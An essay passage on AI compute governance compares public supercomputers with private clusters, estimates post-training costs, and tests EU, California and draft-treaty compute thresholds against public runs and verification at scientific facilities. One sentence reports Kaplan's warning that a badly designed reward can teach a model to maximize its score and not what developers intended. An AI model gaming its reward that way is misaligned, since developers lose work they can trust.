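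The need for experiments puts public machines at a disadvantage whether or not methods are secret. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though single runs have become cheaper, because developers also use it to test ideas and generate artificial training data. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to better algorithms, and lists computing power for experiments as one source of these improvements. A laboratory could skip most of these experiments if it copied a known method, but not if it had to find its own.

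Among projects on public machines, Huginn worked only on the third attempt, and the Apertus team had no time to test other learning rates at scale. A grant that covers one final run at a given size may therefore be too small to produce a good model of that size. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute. If several did, outsiders could estimate how much experimental work precedes each final run.

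Private clusters are also growing much faster. The twelve public machines have a combined 16-bit peak of 1.75 × 10^20 FLOP/s, equal to about 177,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In 2025, OpenAI added capacity equal to all twelve machines about every seven weeks. In 2026, Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, more than the twelve public machines combined.

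If Nesov's forecast of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's next large model is right, El Capitan would need more than four years to do the same training. The public sector cannot compete for the lead with hardware like this. Matching what the leaders could do a year or two earlier is much more feasible, and an agreement that froze the frontier would have to account for that possibility.

### Improving an existing model

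Instead of training a model from scratch, a team with a modest machine can download an open-weight model and improve it through post-training, which includes all training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning.

Post-training can improve a model a great deal. Kaplan's article compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. 机器之心 reports this loss for several OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

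| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, so most of the 22-point rise in their scores probably came from post-training. GPT-4.5 was much better at predicting text but scored lower than both o1 and o3. Three Claude Sonnet models also had nearly identical losses, though their scores rose less, from 130 to 140.5. The figures do not show how much compute each company used for these improvements.

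The cost of a hypothetical project can be calculated, though. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes many attempted answers, at about 2 operations per active parameter for each token. It then learns from the scored attempts, at the usual 6 operations. That makes 8 in all. Suppose a team takes Trinity Large, Arcee's open model with 13 billion active parameters, and has it try a million problems 16 times each, writing 10,000 tokens per attempt:

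8 × 13 × 10^9 parameters × 1.6 × 10^11 tokens ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP

This is little more than 1% of the compute Arcee used to train the model. Generating answers uses chips inefficiently because the model produces one token at a time, and the chip sits idle for much of that time while data loads from memory. At 10% utilisation, the 1,456 H100s in Jean Zay's newest partition would finish in about 32 hours. The job would take about 47,000 GPU-hours, or 8% of what the Lucie team used. A cluster of 128 H100s, which many universities could afford or borrow, would need 15 days.

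Adding knowledge through more pretraining requires more compute. Training the larger Apertus 1.5 model on 2 trillion extra tokens took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 50 times as much as the example. At 32% utilisation, Jean Zay's partition could do that in three weeks.

For small clusters, memory is often a tighter limit than speed. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters in total, which take up 6.4 terabytes during ordinary training, at 16 bytes each. Holding them requires at least 80 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, before counting intermediate results. Low-rank adaptation reduces the memory needed by leaving the original parameters unchanged, at 2 bytes each, and training a small set of additional ones. The model then takes up about 800 gigabytes and could fit on 16 H100s.

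The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The example training run would take three to four months on that hardware. It would need approval because it exceeds the treaty's threshold of 10^22 FLOP for monitored training, but inspectors would not be monitoring the chips.

Small machines may suit reinforcement learning better than pretraining. Many copies of a model can write answers independently, so a slow network matters less. However, Coles and colleagues found on Alps that the software for reinforcement learning broke when run on hundreds of nodes. Teams also need good problems with reliable scoring, and Anthropic has thousands of these training tasks. Kaplan warns that a single badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers intended.

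Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining alone to backfire. Companies would apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller base models, which could make the models less safe. Such a limit would also shift the important work towards jobs that more machines can run, including public ones.

Current law mostly does not regulate this kind of work. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a team that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Trinity Large, that threshold is about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 26 times the compute used in the example. The extra training for Apertus 1.5 used 13% of the original run's compute, so it would also have stayed below the threshold if another team had done it.

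### What each threshold would catch

The table compares runs, grants and machines with the legal and proposed thresholds. The runs are the 15 finished models trained from scratch on public machines for which earlier parts gave or estimated the compute. The grants are the eight allocations compared earlier, each converted at 40% utilisation. The last column shows how many of the twelve machines could each reach the threshold within nine months if used for nothing else.

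| Mark (FLOP) | Source of the mark | Finished runs above it | Grants large enough | Machines able to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | draft treaty, approval needed | 15 | 8 | 12 |
| 10^23 | EU, general-purpose model | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| 10^24 | draft treaty, ban | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 10^25 | EU, systemic risk | 0 | 2 to 4 | 11 |
| 10^26 | California, frontier model | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The six runs above 10^23 are Lucie 7B, Huginn, BLOOM, OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B and the two Apertus models. Huginn belongs there only if its repeated passes through the same layers count as training compute, as they should. The treaty would have banned only the larger Apertus model outright. Its enforcers would have had to approve and monitor the other 14, including models with only 1 to 2 billion parameters.

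No public run has reached 10^25 FLOP, although eleven public machines could do so within nine months. At least two existing grants are large enough on paper: the 2026 grant for AuroraGPT and the grant for Apertus and its related models. The grants for OpenEuroLLM and EUROPA might also be large enough, depending on which machines supply the hours. A regulator who looked only at finished models would miss that public machines could reach the threshold.

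California's SB 53 threshold of 10^26 FLOP now misses many commercial models too. Brookings reports that critics of the law feared it would encourage companies to stay just below that level. Anthropic's disclosure shows that frontier models can end up there simply because methods have improved. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, would cover more commercial models but still none of the finished public ones.

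California may also move away from relying on compute. In November 2026, a state report recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training, and powers to shut down dangerous models in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). As the governor's office describes them, these duties would fall on companies, so a university or national laboratory that trained a model itself might not be covered, whatever the size of the run.

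### If scientific facilities were exempt

A government negotiating a limit on AI training might ask to exempt its scientific computers, to protect research or to keep inspectors away from weapons laboratories. Scher and colleagues' draft has no such exemption in its main rule, the limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. The draft protects some activities, such as developing self-driving cars, based on what an AI system is for rather than where its developers train it.

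An exemption for facilities labelled scientific would leave at least the twelve machines uncounted. Epoch AI estimates that the world's working AI computing power was equal to roughly 16 million H100s at the end of 2025. The twelve machines, with capacity equal to 177,000 H100s, made up about 1% of that. This is lower than the public share of 2% to 20% given earlier for the start of 2025, partly because the twelve are not all of the world's public machines and partly because the global stock of AI chips tripled that year. If the stock tripled again in 2026, their share is now about 0.4%.

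Even a one per cent share can matter under a ban on dangerous training runs. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however many monitored ones exist elsewhere. At the utilisation figures used earlier, the twelve machines could do about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for 1,400 runs at the treaty's ceiling or about 140 at the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Science and weapons work take up most of the machines' time today, but with an exemption, outsiders could not check whether that remained true.

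The uncounted capacity could also grow quickly, because anyone who could get a machine classified as a scientific facility would benefit from the exemption. Argonne's planned Solstice would equal about 250,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, more than all twelve machines combined. If Solstice qualified because it is at Argonne, companies could use their share of its time for commercial training, and that training wouldn't count towards the limit.

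Finding public machines is the easy part of verification, because most public centres already publish an address and a chip count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to confirm where chips are. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed, or special hardware on each chip can report its location remotely. Inspectors could begin the visits immediately, but CNIS would be much harder to verify because it has no published location.

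The purpose of a computing job is harder to determine at a scientific centre than at a commercial one. The first step in Scher and colleagues' monitoring is to distinguish training from the use of finished models, but most jobs on a public machine are neither. Climate and materials simulations can occupy thousands of accelerators for days, just as training does. Job records show who used how many nodes and for how long, but not what the program computed. A thousand chips as fast as H100s would pass the treaty's 10^22 mark in about seven hours at 40% utilisation, so an inspector who could not distinguish simulation from training would have to question almost every large overnight job.
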